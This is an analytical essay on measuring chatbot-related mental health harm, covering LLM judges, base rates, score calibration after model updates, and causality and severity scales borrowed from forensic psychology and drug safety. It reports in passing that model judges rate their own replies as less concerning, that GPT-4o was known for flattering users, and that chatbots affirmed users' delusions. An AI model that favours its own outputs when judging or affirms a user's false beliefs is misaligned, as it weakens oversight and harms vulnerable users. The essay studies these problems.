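Models used as judges can also favour their own replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues had four models judge conversations that included some of their own replies, which they rated as less concerning than other judges did. They did not find a general bias towards models from the same company. Bentley and colleagues recommend combining several judges and not relying solely on a model or its close relatives to evaluate that model. This matters for any company that plans to use its own chatbot to review complaints about that chatbot.

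A judge that always gives the same answer may still be wrong. Lyu and colleagues gave an older open-weight model, Llama 3.3, the rule that a reply to someone in crisis must include a crisis resource. The model gave identical verdicts in three runs. Of 65 replies that already contained an American crisis or emergency number, it marked 55 as lacking one. When the researchers asked only whether a recognised resource was present, the model answered correctly for 54 of those 55, so it could detect the resources but did not use that information properly when it applied the rule.

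This resembles the finding that experts code features better than they combine them, and Lyu and colleagues' alternative is the kind of system Dawes would recommend. The model answers factual questions about the conversation, a text search checks for the crisis number, and a fixed rule combines the answers. Because of the text search, the system can't call for a crisis number that is already there. But it raised a crisis alarm for 39 of 81 messages that didn't need one, compared with 23 for the judge. Each missed 2 of the 13 that did. A major reason for the system's false alarms was that it assumed the worst about any fact the model couldn't determine. An incident score that adds points for everything unknown could have the same problem, though its designers would know which setting to change.

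Agreement between models is even weaker evidence that a classification is correct. In Farber's pilot study of the HCR-20, the three chatbots agreed with one another more than the three criminologists did, but this agreement doesn't show that the chatbots' higher risk ratings were right. Models that learn from similar text may share the same errors, so agreement among three of them is less informative than agreement among three independent raters.

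A company can check a judge's accuracy directly for at least some items. It can look up in its logs how long each user session lasted, and search its chatbot's replies for a crisis number. Before it relies on a judge, it could compare the judge's answers with these records. It should also have clinicians reread a random sample of the reports that the judge rated as minor, without seeing the rating. If reviewers read only the reports rated as serious, they will never find the serious ones that the judge missed.

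## Rare harms and base rates

When serious harm is rare, a clinician who rereads a random sample of reports that a judge rated as minor may read hundreds before finding a serious one. Rarity also means that even a good detector, whether an expert or a formula, raises mostly false alarms, because there are so many unharmed people to misclassify.

### When a test does worse than no test

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than predicting from the base rate alone. If 95% of army recruits complete their training, a psychologist who predicts that every recruit will complete it is right 95% of the time. Using a test that is right 85% of the time instead would make the decisions worse, even if its scores are clearly related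 to the outcome.

Two error rates determine whether a test passes this standard. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone. If the base rate is p, flagging people increases the number of correct decisions only if

sensitivity × p > (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

A test with 90% sensitivity and specificity makes fewer errors than labelling every case harmless only if the base rate exceeds 10%. This comparison treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which few people would accept when the case is a possible suicide. At a base rate of 1%, the same test raises 11 false alarms for every true case it finds. A company might be willing to make 11 unnecessary telephone calls to reach one person in danger, but it shouldn't send the police to 11 people who are in no danger to do so.

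Meehl and Rosen complained that psychologists who published tests hardly ever reported base rates. Doctors have made a similar mistake. In 1978 Ward Casscells and two colleagues described to 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, then asked how likely someone with a positive result was to have the disease. The right answer is about 2%, but only 11 of the 60 gave it, and the most common answer was 95%. This mistake is easier to avoid when the problem is stated in counts of people instead of percentages.

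### A million users in one week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) still cited this estimate a year later.

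0.07% of a million weekly users is 700 people. In a hypothetical example, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity is followed by a human reviewer with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Users with signs | Users without signs | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 700 | 999,300 | |
| Flagged by the detector | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| Still flagged after the second review | 504 | 999 | 34% |

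By Meehl and Rosen's standard, the detector is much worse than having no detector, because it is wrong about 10,063 people, and a company that assumed all its users were well would be wrong about only 700. The detector is still worth having if the company is willing to check 16 healthy users for each one who needs help.

At ten minutes per flag, checking the detector's 10,623 flags would take about 1,770 hours, or 44 full-time reviewers for every million users. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to check.

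The second review removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, but it also drops 126 people who really do show signs. Together the two stages miss 196 of the 700. The effect of each stage is easiest to follow in odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The odds start at about 1 to 1,428. The detector multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, which gives 1 to 16. The reviewer multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.10 = 8, which gives about 1 to 2, or 34%.

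The same detector would do very well in a group where the problem was common. If 30% of the users whose relatives write to the company show signs, the detector would flag 277 of every 1,000 such users, and 270 of those flags would be right. A company therefore can't apply a positive predictive value measured on complaints to a scan of all conversations.

### When the second reviewer makes the same mistakes

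The 34% figure depends on the reviewer's errors being independent of the detector's, which is unlikely if both read the same text. The same text may mislead both, for example when a novelist asks for help with a deluded narrator or a user pastes in messages from a sick brother.

The table shows what happens if the reviewer keeps the same 504 true cases but accepts more of the false ones.

| False alarms that the reviewer accepts | Number | Positive predictive value |
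|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 999 | 34% |
| 30% | 2,998 | 14% |
| 50% | 4,997 | 9% |
| 100% | 9,993 | 5% |

In the last row, the second review makes the results worse, because it loses true cases without removing any false alarms. Yet the reviewer could still have a specificity of 90% across all 999,300 users without signs. That rate allows 99,930 errors, which could include all 9,993 of the detector's false alarms.

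A company should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy on conversations that the detector has already flagged. It could also give the second reviewer different evidence, such as the user's earlier conversations or a call to a trusted contact, and withhold the detector's reason for the flag. Correlated errors can help slightly, since a reviewer may recognise more than 80% of the true cases if the detector has picked out the obvious ones. But this won't make up for accepting many false alarms, because they far outnumber the true cases.

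### What the prevalence estimates count

OpenAI's 0.07% comes from a detector too, so false alarms could inflate it. Suppose a system with 90% sensitivity and 99.95% specificity flags 700 users in a million. About 500 of those flags would be false, and the true rate would be about 0.02%. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly, and that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of unsafe conversations. It doesn't publish the system's error rates in the post, so outsiders can't correct the estimate.

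Other estimates of rare harms count different things.

| Source | What was counted | Among whom | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users in one week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | Users in one week | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Users in one week | 0.15% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Chatbot use that worsened psychosis, according to medical notes | Mental health patients over about 40 months | 0.013% |

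Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 patients at a medical centre in Tennessee for words related to AI, and then read the matching notes of patients with a psychotic disorder. They found 28 whose chatbot use had made their psychosis worse. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode. The researchers think people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be particularly vulnerable.

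They write that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. It is hard to see how, because their figure is a share of patients over more than three years, not of weekly users or messages. The numbers could be similar even if one study had missed nine-tenths of its cases.

Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for harmful effects of chatbots. Neuroscience News reports that the search found 38 cases. That is coincidentally also 0.07%, but of people already in psychiatric care. PsyPost reports that doctors in that hospital system do not routinely ask patients about technology, so the researchers found only patients who happened to mention a chatbot. Some of those patients might have got worse without using one.

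### Why incident reports give no base rate

Medical records at least have a known number of patients behind them. Incident reports, which come only from people who chose to write, do not. Their number depends on three quantities:

reports = users × rate of harm × share of harms that somebody reports

Suppose a chatbot has ten million users and the company receives 200 reports of harm, each from a different user. If people report every harm, one user in 50,000 is harmed. If they report only one harm in 100, the rate is one in 500. The company can't tell from the reports alone which rate is correct. A newspaper story about chatbot delusions could also double the number of reports in a month without any change in the amount of harm.

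Clinicians' experience has the same limitation. In Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, a forensic psychiatrist in California says chatbots intensified the delusions of two of about 30 people she evaluated in a year. That is about 7%, but the people she evaluated were facing charges for violent felonies. A psychologist in Tennessee counted seven patients in a year, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many patients were using chatbots.

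Reports can still help a company build a score. The company could compare 200 people who came to harm with 200 who did not, and find which features distinguish them. The score might then work for ranking other users by risk, but its probabilities would be too high, because half the people in the sample came to harm. If the score gives a user an 80% chance of harm, the odds in that sample are 4 to 1. For a user with the same score in a population where the rate is 0.07%, the odds would be 4 × 0.0007 / 0.9993, which is a probability of about 0.3%. To make this correction, the company needs a base rate from another source, such as a follow-up of randomly chosen users.

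### When the population changes

Even a score based on a good base rate may give the wrong probabilities for a new group. Wirove, Olver and Haag (2022), in *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised*, tested the VRAG-R on people in Alberta whom courts had found not criminally responsible because of a mental disorder. It ranked them about as well as it ranks other groups, with an AUC of 0.71 for violence within five years. But the tool's published rates predicted that about 101 of 383 people would be convicted of a new violent offence in that time, and only 22 were, an overestimate by a factor of 4.6.

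In the highest of the tool's nine bands, the published rate of violent reoffending was 80%, but only five of 27 people (19%) in the Alberta group reoffended violently. The Alberta group scored lower on average than the group behind the published rates, but that doesn't explain the difference, because Wirove and colleagues compared people in the same bands. The Alberta group also wasn't very different from the people the tool was built on, since about half of the men in the developers' Ontario sample had received the same verdict.

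Good release decisions by Alberta's review boards and violence that never led to a conviction may partly explain this. Whatever the reason, an assessor who used a well-tested tool correctly and told a review board that a man in the top band had an 80% chance of violence would have overstated the risk about fourfold.

This kind of error is fairly easy to repair once somebody has collected local outcomes. Wirove and colleagues fitted a new curve to the Alberta data, keeping the scores and changing only the probabilities attached to them:

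log odds of violence within five years = −2.856 + 0.040 × score

A score of 32, about the average in the top band, gives log odds of −1.576, or a probability of 17%. The new curve is uncertain because only 22 people had reoffended.

FoVOx, a Swedish tool that forecasts violence by patients leaving forensic psychiatric care, had nearly the opposite problem. In *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, Sivak, Forsman and colleagues (2026) tested it on 767 people discharged between 2014 and 2023. Its predicted probabilities remained mostly accurate, but its AUC fell from 0.77 in the earlier group used to build it to 0.69 for violence within one year and 0.71 within two. The researchers then fitted a new version with extra items, such as treatment with the antipsychotic clozapine, and the AUC returned to 0.77. However, they have tested that version only on the patients they used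 to build it.

FoVOx also shows that a high cut-off can miss most cases when the outcome is uncommon. At a threshold of 20% risk, the original tool flagged only 2% of the people who went on to commit a violent offence within a year. The rest were among the many patients with lower predicted risks. At a threshold of 5%, it flagged 70% of the people who reoffended, but also 43% of those who did not.

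### What a model update does to a score

A chatbot can change much faster than a forensic population. OpenAI estimated in its 2025 post that an update to GPT-5 had led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in difficult mental health conversations. A company that had fitted a score to users of the earlier version would have to check whether the score still worked.

In the simplest case, which resembles Alberta's, the update halves everyone's risk. Suppose 20% of users with high scores and 5% of those with low scores came to further harm before the update. The rates are now 10% and 2.5%. Users with high scores are still more likely to come to further harm, so the company only has to lower its estimate of the risk in each group.

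An update could also change how well each item predicts harm. Long sessions may have predicted harm because they gave the chatbot more time to affirm a delusion. If the new model challenges delusions, session length may predict much less. Affirmation might predict harm more strongly, because if the chatbot now rarely affirms false beliefs, the users who still get it to do so may be those most determined to hear it. The old weights would then be wrong as well as the old probabilities, and the company would need many more outcomes to correct them.

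Bergson and colleagues' data can't show whether this has already happened. Of the 28 cases, 24 (about 86%) appeared in the notes after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering users, in May 2024, while only about 57% of the study period fell after that date. But more people were using chatbots by then, and more clinicians had heard of the problem and might have written it down. The researchers say their design can't show that GPT-4o was the cause.

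A company can check for drift by dividing the number of harms its score predicted by the number it observed. Wirove and colleagues give the 95% confidence interval for this ratio, where E is the expected number and O the observed number:

E/O × e^(±1.96 / √O)

If 20 users come to harm, the interval around the ratio of observed to predicted cases runs from about 0.65 to 1.55 times that ratio. The score would have to predict at least 55% too many cases, or 35% too few, before the company could be reasonably sure that the predictions were wrong. With a harm rate of 2%, the company would need to follow 1,000 users to observe 20 cases, and it could easily replace the model during six months of follow-up. It should at least record the model version with every report, so that it doesn't unknowingly mix users of different versions.

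Better measurement can also look like a change in the harm. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones, because its definitions and tools will change. Running the old detector on a sample of new conversations would help separate real changes in the harm from changes in measurement.

### Whether a group's rate applies to one person

Suppose a company did know that 35% of users like the man in the invented case relapse within six months. Forensic psychologists have argued over whether one can infer anything about him in particular from such a figure.

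In 2007 Stephen Hart, who helped develop the HCR-20, and his colleagues Christine Michie and David Cooke argued that the margins of error for individuals were "so high as to render the test results virtually meaningless". In one band of the original VRAG, 35% of 116 offenders had been violent again. The standard margin of error puts the true rate for such people between 27% and 44%. They then replaced the 116 in the formula with 1, to represent a single offender, and got a range of 3% to 91%.

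They compared this to a card game in which the player wins unless the card is a diamond. Over 10,000 deals, the player can expect to win between 74% and 76% of the time. For a single deal, their method gives a range of 12% to 99%. The comparison seems to count against them, because with a full, shuffled deck the chance of winning a single deal is exactly 75%. That chance isn't uncertain just because the player doesn't know which card will come up.

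Karl Hanson and Philip Howard made a related reply in 2010, arguing that the 95% range for an individual doesn't measure the quality of a tool. A person either reoffends or doesn't, so a range meant to cover 95% of possible results has to include both outcomes whenever the probability of reoffending is between 5% and 95%. They imagined a test that sorted offenders perfectly into a group with a 94% risk and a group with a 6% risk. Such a test would transform the work of prisons, yet the ranges for individuals in the two groups would overlap completely.

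Hanson and Howard also pointed out that the objection applies to SPJ even when it leaves out the numbers. An assessor who calls one man "high" risk and another "low" must mean that the first is more likely to be violent. Unless "low" means less than 5% and "high" more than 95%, the same overlapping ranges apply. A reviewer's idea of "high" can also become outdated after a model update, which would be harder to notice without a predicted rate to check.

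In the most thorough reply, *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, the statisticians Imrey and Dawid (2015) call the calculation with n = 1 "numerological rather than statistical". The formula describes a sample of n people, and setting n to 1 can't make it describe a particular member of the group.

They go further and argue that nobody could calculate a margin of error for an individual's risk from this kind of data. Suppose that 60% of a group reoffend. Perhaps every member had a 60% chance, or perhaps 60% were certain to reoffend and the rest were certain not to. If researchers observe each person only once, they get the same data in both cases, however many people they study. To distinguish the two cases, they would have to observe the same people repeatedly, as doctors can with migraines or epileptic seizures.

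Imrey and Dawid distinguish an individual risk in this sense from an "individualized" risk, which is the rate among people who share the relevant characteristics. Actuarial tools provide individualized risks. Such a rate may be a reasonable guess at a person's own risk if nothing else relevant is known about him, and it can be useful without being certain. If someone had a 50% chance of attempting murder next week, we would consider protecting the victim even though we couldn't predict whether the attempt would happen. Imrey and Dawid refute a bad argument against actuarial tools, but they don't argue for the tools or take a position on how courts should use them. Skeem and Monahan do consider group-based tools useful for assessing an individual's risk.

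For chatbot users, a company does have repeated observations of some behaviour. Its logs might show that one user talks through the night twice a week and another has done so once in a year, and it could estimate a separate rate for each of them. It can't do this for a first psychotic episode or a suicide. There, the reviewer can only report the group's rate and say what might make this user different. For the man in the invented case, that might be:

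> About 35% of users with similar reports relapsed within six months. His risk may be higher or lower, because the score does not account for his treatment or his partner's support.

### How extremism assessors dealt with rare outcomes

People who assess the risk of terrorism face an even rarer outcome, and most of them have turned to SPJ. Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues explain in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* that this is partly because so few known extremists commit another attack that researchers can hardly test a formula, and any formula would raise many false alarms. Critics of actuarial tools also argued that too little was known about the risk factors, that the factors that lead to radical opinions might differ from those that lead to violence, and that the factors might not add up as they do for ordinary crime.

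Some of these arguments have weakened. The review cites a meta-analysis which found that similar factors predict radical attitudes and violent behaviour, and a study in which additional risk factors improved the prediction of attacks. Outcomes are still scarce, which hinders testing SPJ as much as testing a formula.

Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues searched for tests of these tools published up to the end of 2021 and found 20 studies, with 1,106 participants in total, covering five SPJ tools and one actuarial scale. None of the studies assessed people first and then waited to see who became violent. An SPJ tool called the TRAP-18 had the most favourable results. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with violent outcomes, but the researchers knew the outcomes when they made the ratings. The results also varied widely between studies. Nearly all the samples relied on public information,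 such as news articles and biographies, which is likely to be fuller for people who have carried out an attack.

Raters agreed well in research, with kappas from 0.76 to 0.93, but one of the two studies of everyday practice found kappas as low as 0.47. The reviewers couldn't recommend any tool over another. They still consider the tools useful as checklists of factors to think about and possible targets for help, as long as nobody bases an important security decision on a tool alone.

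An AI company could easily repeat this history by adopting an SPJ guide because it has no outcome data and then never collecting any. It would have less excuse than the extremism researchers because it would have plenty of people to follow up. If OpenAI's estimate is even roughly right, hundreds of every million weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company would need their consent and a way to find out months later whether they had been in hospital. It would also need to include some users its detector had not flagged.

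## Judging the severity and cause of harm that has already happened

A company could check its forecasts by following up with users, but this would not show whether its chatbot had contributed to the breakdown of the man in the invented case. The chatbot may have caused his first episode or had nothing to do with it, whether or not he relapses next spring.

Meehl and his successors compared formulas with experts by counting correct predictions. To do the same for findings of cause, or to set actuarial weights, researchers would need a list of cases in which they knew the true cause, and nobody has one for chatbot harm. The finding that formulas forecast at least as well as unaided experts might also hold for judging causal contribution, but nobody can test that without such a list. The research on agreement between reviewers still applies, because researchers can measure agreement without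 knowing the true cause.

A company could instead ask a panel of experts to judge the cause in 300 reports, then find the weights that best reproduce the panel's verdicts. In Dawes's studies, formulas fitted to a judge's predictions were more accurate than the judge, but Dawes could show this only because he knew the outcomes. A formula for cause would consistently repeat any mistake that the panel shared, such as blaming chatbots too readily.

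### What a comparison of groups can show

Groups of users come closer to supplying the missing outcome. Suppose a company has an update that should make its chatbot flatter people less, and gives it to a random half of 200,000 users six months before the rest. In that time, 200 of the users with the old version have a breakdown, compared with 120 of those with the new one. The share of the old version's breakdowns that the update would have prevented is

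(200 − 120) / 200 = 40%

With these numbers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 52%. The data don't show which 80 of the 200 people would have stayed well. The true share might also be higher, because if flattery kept some lonely users from a breakdown, the old version must have harmed more than 80 others to produce the same totals.

For a user like the man in the invented case, a reviewer could start from the 40%, then consider what makes him different. This method comes closest to an actuarial estimate of cause, but the company would have to learn of breakdowns among 200,000 people, and the comparison covers only two versions of one chatbot.

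### Two methods from drug safety

Drug safety is a closer comparison than forensic psychology. When a patient falls ill after taking a medicine, somebody has to decide whether the medicine caused the illness, often from one incomplete report about a person who was already unwell. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) cites a review that had counted 34 methods for doing this by 2008. The two most widely used, according to *Adverse drug reaction and causality assessment scales* (Zaki, 2011), are the Naranjo scale and the WHO-UMC system, which comes from the World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala.

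The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, is a fixed-formula score. The assessor answers ten questions with "yes", "no" or "don't know" and adds up the points. "Don't know" always scores 0. A total of 9 or more makes the drug a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The table applies the questions to the invented case, treating the chatbot as the drug. The two reviewers have the same file.

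| Question | Yes / no | Strict reviewer | Generous reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there already conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 / 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 2. Did the event follow the drug? | +2 / −1 | 0 | +2 |
| 3. Did the patient improve after stopping the drug or taking an antidote? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Did the reaction return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 / −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Could other causes alone have produced the reaction? | −1 / +2 | −1 | +2 |
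| 6. Did the reaction return with a placebo? | −1 / +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Was the drug at a toxic level in the blood? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Did the severity change with the dose? | +1 / 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted this way to a similar drug before? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 / 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | 0, doubtful | 7, probable |

The generous reviewer treats published accounts of chatbot delusions as conclusive, although Morrin and colleagues say that their own accounts can't establish cause. She accepts the partner's word that the man's chatbot use began before his illness, doubts that someone with one past depressive episode would have developed grandiose delusions without the chatbot, and counts longer sessions as a higher dose. The strict reviewer disagrees on all four points, though both reviewers have followed the instructions.

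Several of the questions fail for a chatbot:

- **Dose.** It could mean hours of use, the number of messages or how strongly the chatbot agreed. The illness can also raise the dose, since a man who hardly sleeps has more time to chat. Severity and hours would then rise together even if the chatbot did no harm.
- **Withdrawal.** In hospital, the man probably lost access to the chatbot just as he began to receive medication and regular sleep. If he improved, any of these could be the reason. Antipsychotic drugs relieve delusions whatever started them, so they don't work as an antidote in the sense of the third question.
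- **Re-exposure.** No doctor would send him back to the chatbot to see what happened. If he went back by himself and relapsed, the scale would add two points, but such illnesses often return anyway, and the company might have replaced the model in the meantime.
- **Placebo and blood level.** Neither has a counterpart here. A company could build a neutral chatbot for research, but nobody gave the man one.

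On the known facts, his case can score at most 7, so it cannot be rated "definite". Another fault is that a file that answers none of the questions totals 0, so it gets the same label, "doubtful", as a file with evidence that clears the chatbot.

The WHO-UMC system avoids this fault. The assessor considers timing, other explanations and what happened after the patient stopped the drug, then chooses a category by judgment. The causal categories are "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely". If there is too little information to choose one, the assessor uses "conditional" when more is expected and "unassessable" when it can't be obtained. The system resembles SPJ, except that the assessor doesn't have to rate each factor separately. The man's case would probably be "possible", because the timing fits but an illness of his own could also explain the harm. A reviewer waiting for the company's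 logs could choose "conditional".

Neither method measures how much the drug contributed. Mouton and colleagues point out that a category reflects the assessor's uncertainty about the evidence, not a property of the reaction. A reviewer might be certain that a chatbot contributed slightly to a harm, or think it only possible that the chatbot caused all of it. An incident form therefore needs separate entries for how sure the reviewer is that the chatbot contributed and how much it contributed.

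Some of the failed questions have substitutes. A reviewer with the full logs could check whether the grandiose idea first appeared in the man's messages or the chatbot's, and whether he slept better during a week without his phone. Unlike a drug maker, the company can also rerun the conversation with a different model and see whether the replies would have been safer. That would answer half of the causal question, since nobody can test whether safer replies would have changed what happened to the man.

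### How far drug-safety assessors agree

Assessors who gave only an opinion about a drug's role used to disagree often, and in 1986 one critic called the practice "neither reproducible, valid, nor accountable". The Naranjo scale improved agreement in its developers' own tests, but two later comparisons by other researchers found no such advantage. Mouton and colleagues recount that, in the developers' tests, pairs of raters had kappas of 0.21 to 0.37 when they used only broad categories and 0.69 to 0.86 once they used the scale. Those tests used published case reports, which contain much more information than a routine hospital file.

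The Liverpool tool, a flowchart based on the Naranjo questions, has a similar history. *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* reports an overall kappa of 0.45 for seven raters who used the Naranjo scale on 40 cases. The Liverpool flowchart eventually reached 0.60, but its kappa was only 0.43 for 37 published case reports.

Mouton and colleagues then tested the flowchart against the WHO-UMC system in South Africa. Four experienced raters assessed 48 suspected reactions. For each case, two randomly chosen raters used the flowchart and the other two used the WHO-UMC system.

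| | WHO-UMC system | Liverpool tool |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 34 of 48 cases | 22 of 48 cases |
| Extreme disagreement | 3 of 48 cases | 7 of 48 cases |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| ICC | 0.86 | 0.61 |

Raters in this study agreed more when they used guided judgment than when they used the flowchart, although fixed rules might be expected to make reviewers agree. However, the raters already knew how to judge by overall impression and had only just learned to use the flowchart. They also knew the purpose of the study, and there were only four of them.

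Two of the flowchart's questions caused much of the disagreement. One was how likely an underlying disease was to have caused the event, and the odds of answering "low" were about five times as high for clinicians as for pharmacists. The other was whether objective evidence supported the drug's mechanism, and one pharmacist gave seven of the nine positive answers. Naranjo's team had also found that raters disagreed most about alternative causes. Using a formula to judge causation doesn't make the judgment objective if raters must still judge causation to answer one of its items.

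The flowchart also discarded information. In about half of the assessments, it never led raters to the question about re-exposure, which is often the best evidence that a drug was responsible. The raters didn't know how to proceed when the patient had died or when two drugs might have acted together. An incident team would face both problems, since some reports concern deaths and many users also take medication or drugs.

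The WHO-UMC system does not always produce good agreement either. In *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017) had four judges apply ten methods to 44 cases from a Brazilian hospital. They considered the WHO-UMC system the most consistent, but its kappa was only 0.36, compared with 0.61 in the other study. Because agreement can vary this much, a company should measure it among its own reviewers before relying on either method.

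The two methods can also classify the same case differently. Shukla, Jhaj and colleagues (2021), in *Agreement between WHO-UMC causality scale and the Naranjo algorithm for causality assessment*, found no agreement between them. If one company rates cases "probable" by score and another rates them "probable" by guided judgment, their counts should not be added together.

Reviewers can also be consistent over time and still disagree with each other. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, a team of experts reread the files of 25 patients a year after its first review and mostly reached the same conclusions about whether a drug had harmed them (kappa 0.74). Agreement between reviewers was only 0.24, though with a wide margin of error. A company that compared its reviewers' judgments only with their own earlier ones would therefore overestimate how reliable those judgments are.

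Deciding whether the harm was avoidable is harder still. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, six reviewers judged 50 reports of drug reactions and agreed with an overall kappa of 0.31. An incident reviewer makes a similar judgment when she decides that a chatbot should have ended a conversation.

### What counts as the right answer

Researchers test the accuracy of a causal score by comparing it with another judgment, which in drug safety is usually more expert opinion. Murayama, Sakuma and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the assessment of adverse drug reactions using the Naranjo Algorithm*, applied the Naranjo scale to 1,579 suspected reactions in Japanese hospitals. Physicians concluded that 997 were real. Compared with their conclusions, the scale had an AUC of 0.92, far above the roughly 0.7 that tools for forecasting violence achieve.

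The figure for violence tools measures how well they predict future events, while the Naranjo figure of 0.92 measures how closely the scale's totals matched opinions that physicians formed from much the same facts. One physician also worked on both the scores and the final classifications. The 0.92 therefore shows that the scale can reproduce the judgments of experts who review the same files, but not that either the scale or the experts identified the true causes.

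Of the reactions that the physicians had confirmed, 61% scored 5 or higher on the scale, the threshold for "probable", as did 6% of those they had rejected. A company that investigated only cases at or above this threshold would therefore ignore about two in five of those its own experts would have attributed to the chatbot.

The scale did just as well without its last five questions, because almost every answer to them was "no" or "don't know". A version with only four yes-or-no questions also had an AUC of 0.92. Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021), in *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*, found the same problem in 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital, where the answer to four questions was "unknown" more than 85% of the time. A shorter list would also suit chatbot harm, but two of the four questions Murayama and colleagues kept, on withdrawal and re-exposure,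 are among the least suitable for a chatbot.

The physicians confirmed 86% of the suspected reactions for which conclusive reports already existed and 23% of the others. Part of this gap is circular, because they consulted the literature when they decided. Familiar harms are therefore more likely to be confirmed than new ones. A chatbot harm that nobody had described before would score a point lower on the scale, and the reviewer might also be less confident about it, even though new harms are the ones the company most needs to notice.

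General scales can also do badly on particular kinds of harm. *Vaccine-Related Autoimmune Hepatitis* notes that the Naranjo scale, compared with a method designed for liver injury, had a sensitivity of 54% and a negative predictive value of 29%. Most of the liver injuries that were classified as unrelated to the drug on the Naranjo scale were therefore probably due to it. A single causal score for every kind of chatbot harm might fail in the same way, since a delusion that grows over nine months leaves different evidence from an overdose after one bad answer.

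Language models have trouble with the same questions as people. In *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, a small medical model agreed with human assessors more than 80% of the time on six questions, including those about re-exposure, placebo and blood level. Agreement was between 53% and 64% on timing, alternative causes and objective evidence, and lower still on earlier reports. Agreement on the six questions may have been high because the usual answer to them is "don't know". A newer model would probably do better, but it would still lack a record of true causes to learn from.

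### Severity on an anchored scale

Severity is better suited to a scale because each level can refer to something that happened. The World Health Organization has five classes of harm. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) used them in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* to study AI models that help doctors with diagnosis. The chatbot examples in the table are invented.

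| Class | Meaning, in brief | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| None | No symptoms and no treatment needed | A user finds a reply upsetting but is soon fine |
| Mild | Slight or short-lived loss of function, with little or no treatment | A user sleeps badly for a week and sees his doctor once |
| Moderate | More than minimal treatment, a longer hospital stay, or lasting harm | A user needs several weeks of psychiatric treatment |
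| Severe | Life-saving or other major treatment, a shorter life, or major lasting harm | A user survives a suicide attempt after intensive care |
| Death | The incident probably caused the death or brought it forward | A user dies after following dangerous advice |

Lopez and colleagues wrote 259 poor recommendations that an inexperienced doctor might make for 61 published medical cases. Clinicians rated how much harm each could do, and a second clinician independently rated 114 of them. The two ratings matched 78.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.72. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 23% agreement, since the ratings were spread over several classes.

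The disagreements were also mostly small. Kappa rose to 0.81 with linear weighting and 0.88 with quadratic weighting, both of which give partial credit for near misses. With five classes, confusing "mild" with "moderate" counts a quarter as much as confusing "none" with "death" under linear weighting, and a sixteenth as much under quadratic weighting.

The clinicians had a complete medical case and were rating harm that might follow from bad advice. An incident reviewer knows what actually happened to the user, which should make the rating easier, but usually has a much less complete record of the case. Anchors don't guarantee agreement, as Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists showed. However, the replies they rated probably varied much less than Lopez and colleagues' recommendations, which ranged from harmless to potentially fatal. Anchors probably help most when cases differ widely, as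 incident reports do.

The anchors for cause, such as "probable" and "possible", describe how convinced the reviewer is, so a discharge letter can't confirm them. Murali and colleagues found that the severity of a reaction was poorly correlated with its Naranjo category, which rates how likely it is that the drug caused the reaction. A form that used severity in place of cause, or the reverse, would therefore often mislead.

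The World Health Organization's classes would need some changes for chatbot harm. The "death" class includes a judgment about cause, because it requires that the incident probably caused or hastened the death. If a user died after a trivial exchange about the weather, a reviewer couldn't use the class without first deciding that the exchange had probably contributed to the death. A company should define the class as "the user died" and record the cause separately.

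The classes also cover only health. The man in the invented case lost his job, and about a third of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed describe a relationship breaking down. These losses need their own scale, because without one a reviewer will either ignore them or force them into a medical class.

Under the medical classes, the man's harm would probably be "moderate" for now, but under the European Commission's draft it would be "serious" because he was admitted to hospital. If he still couldn't work a year later, the medical rating might rise to "severe". The reviewer should therefore date the rating and plan a second one.

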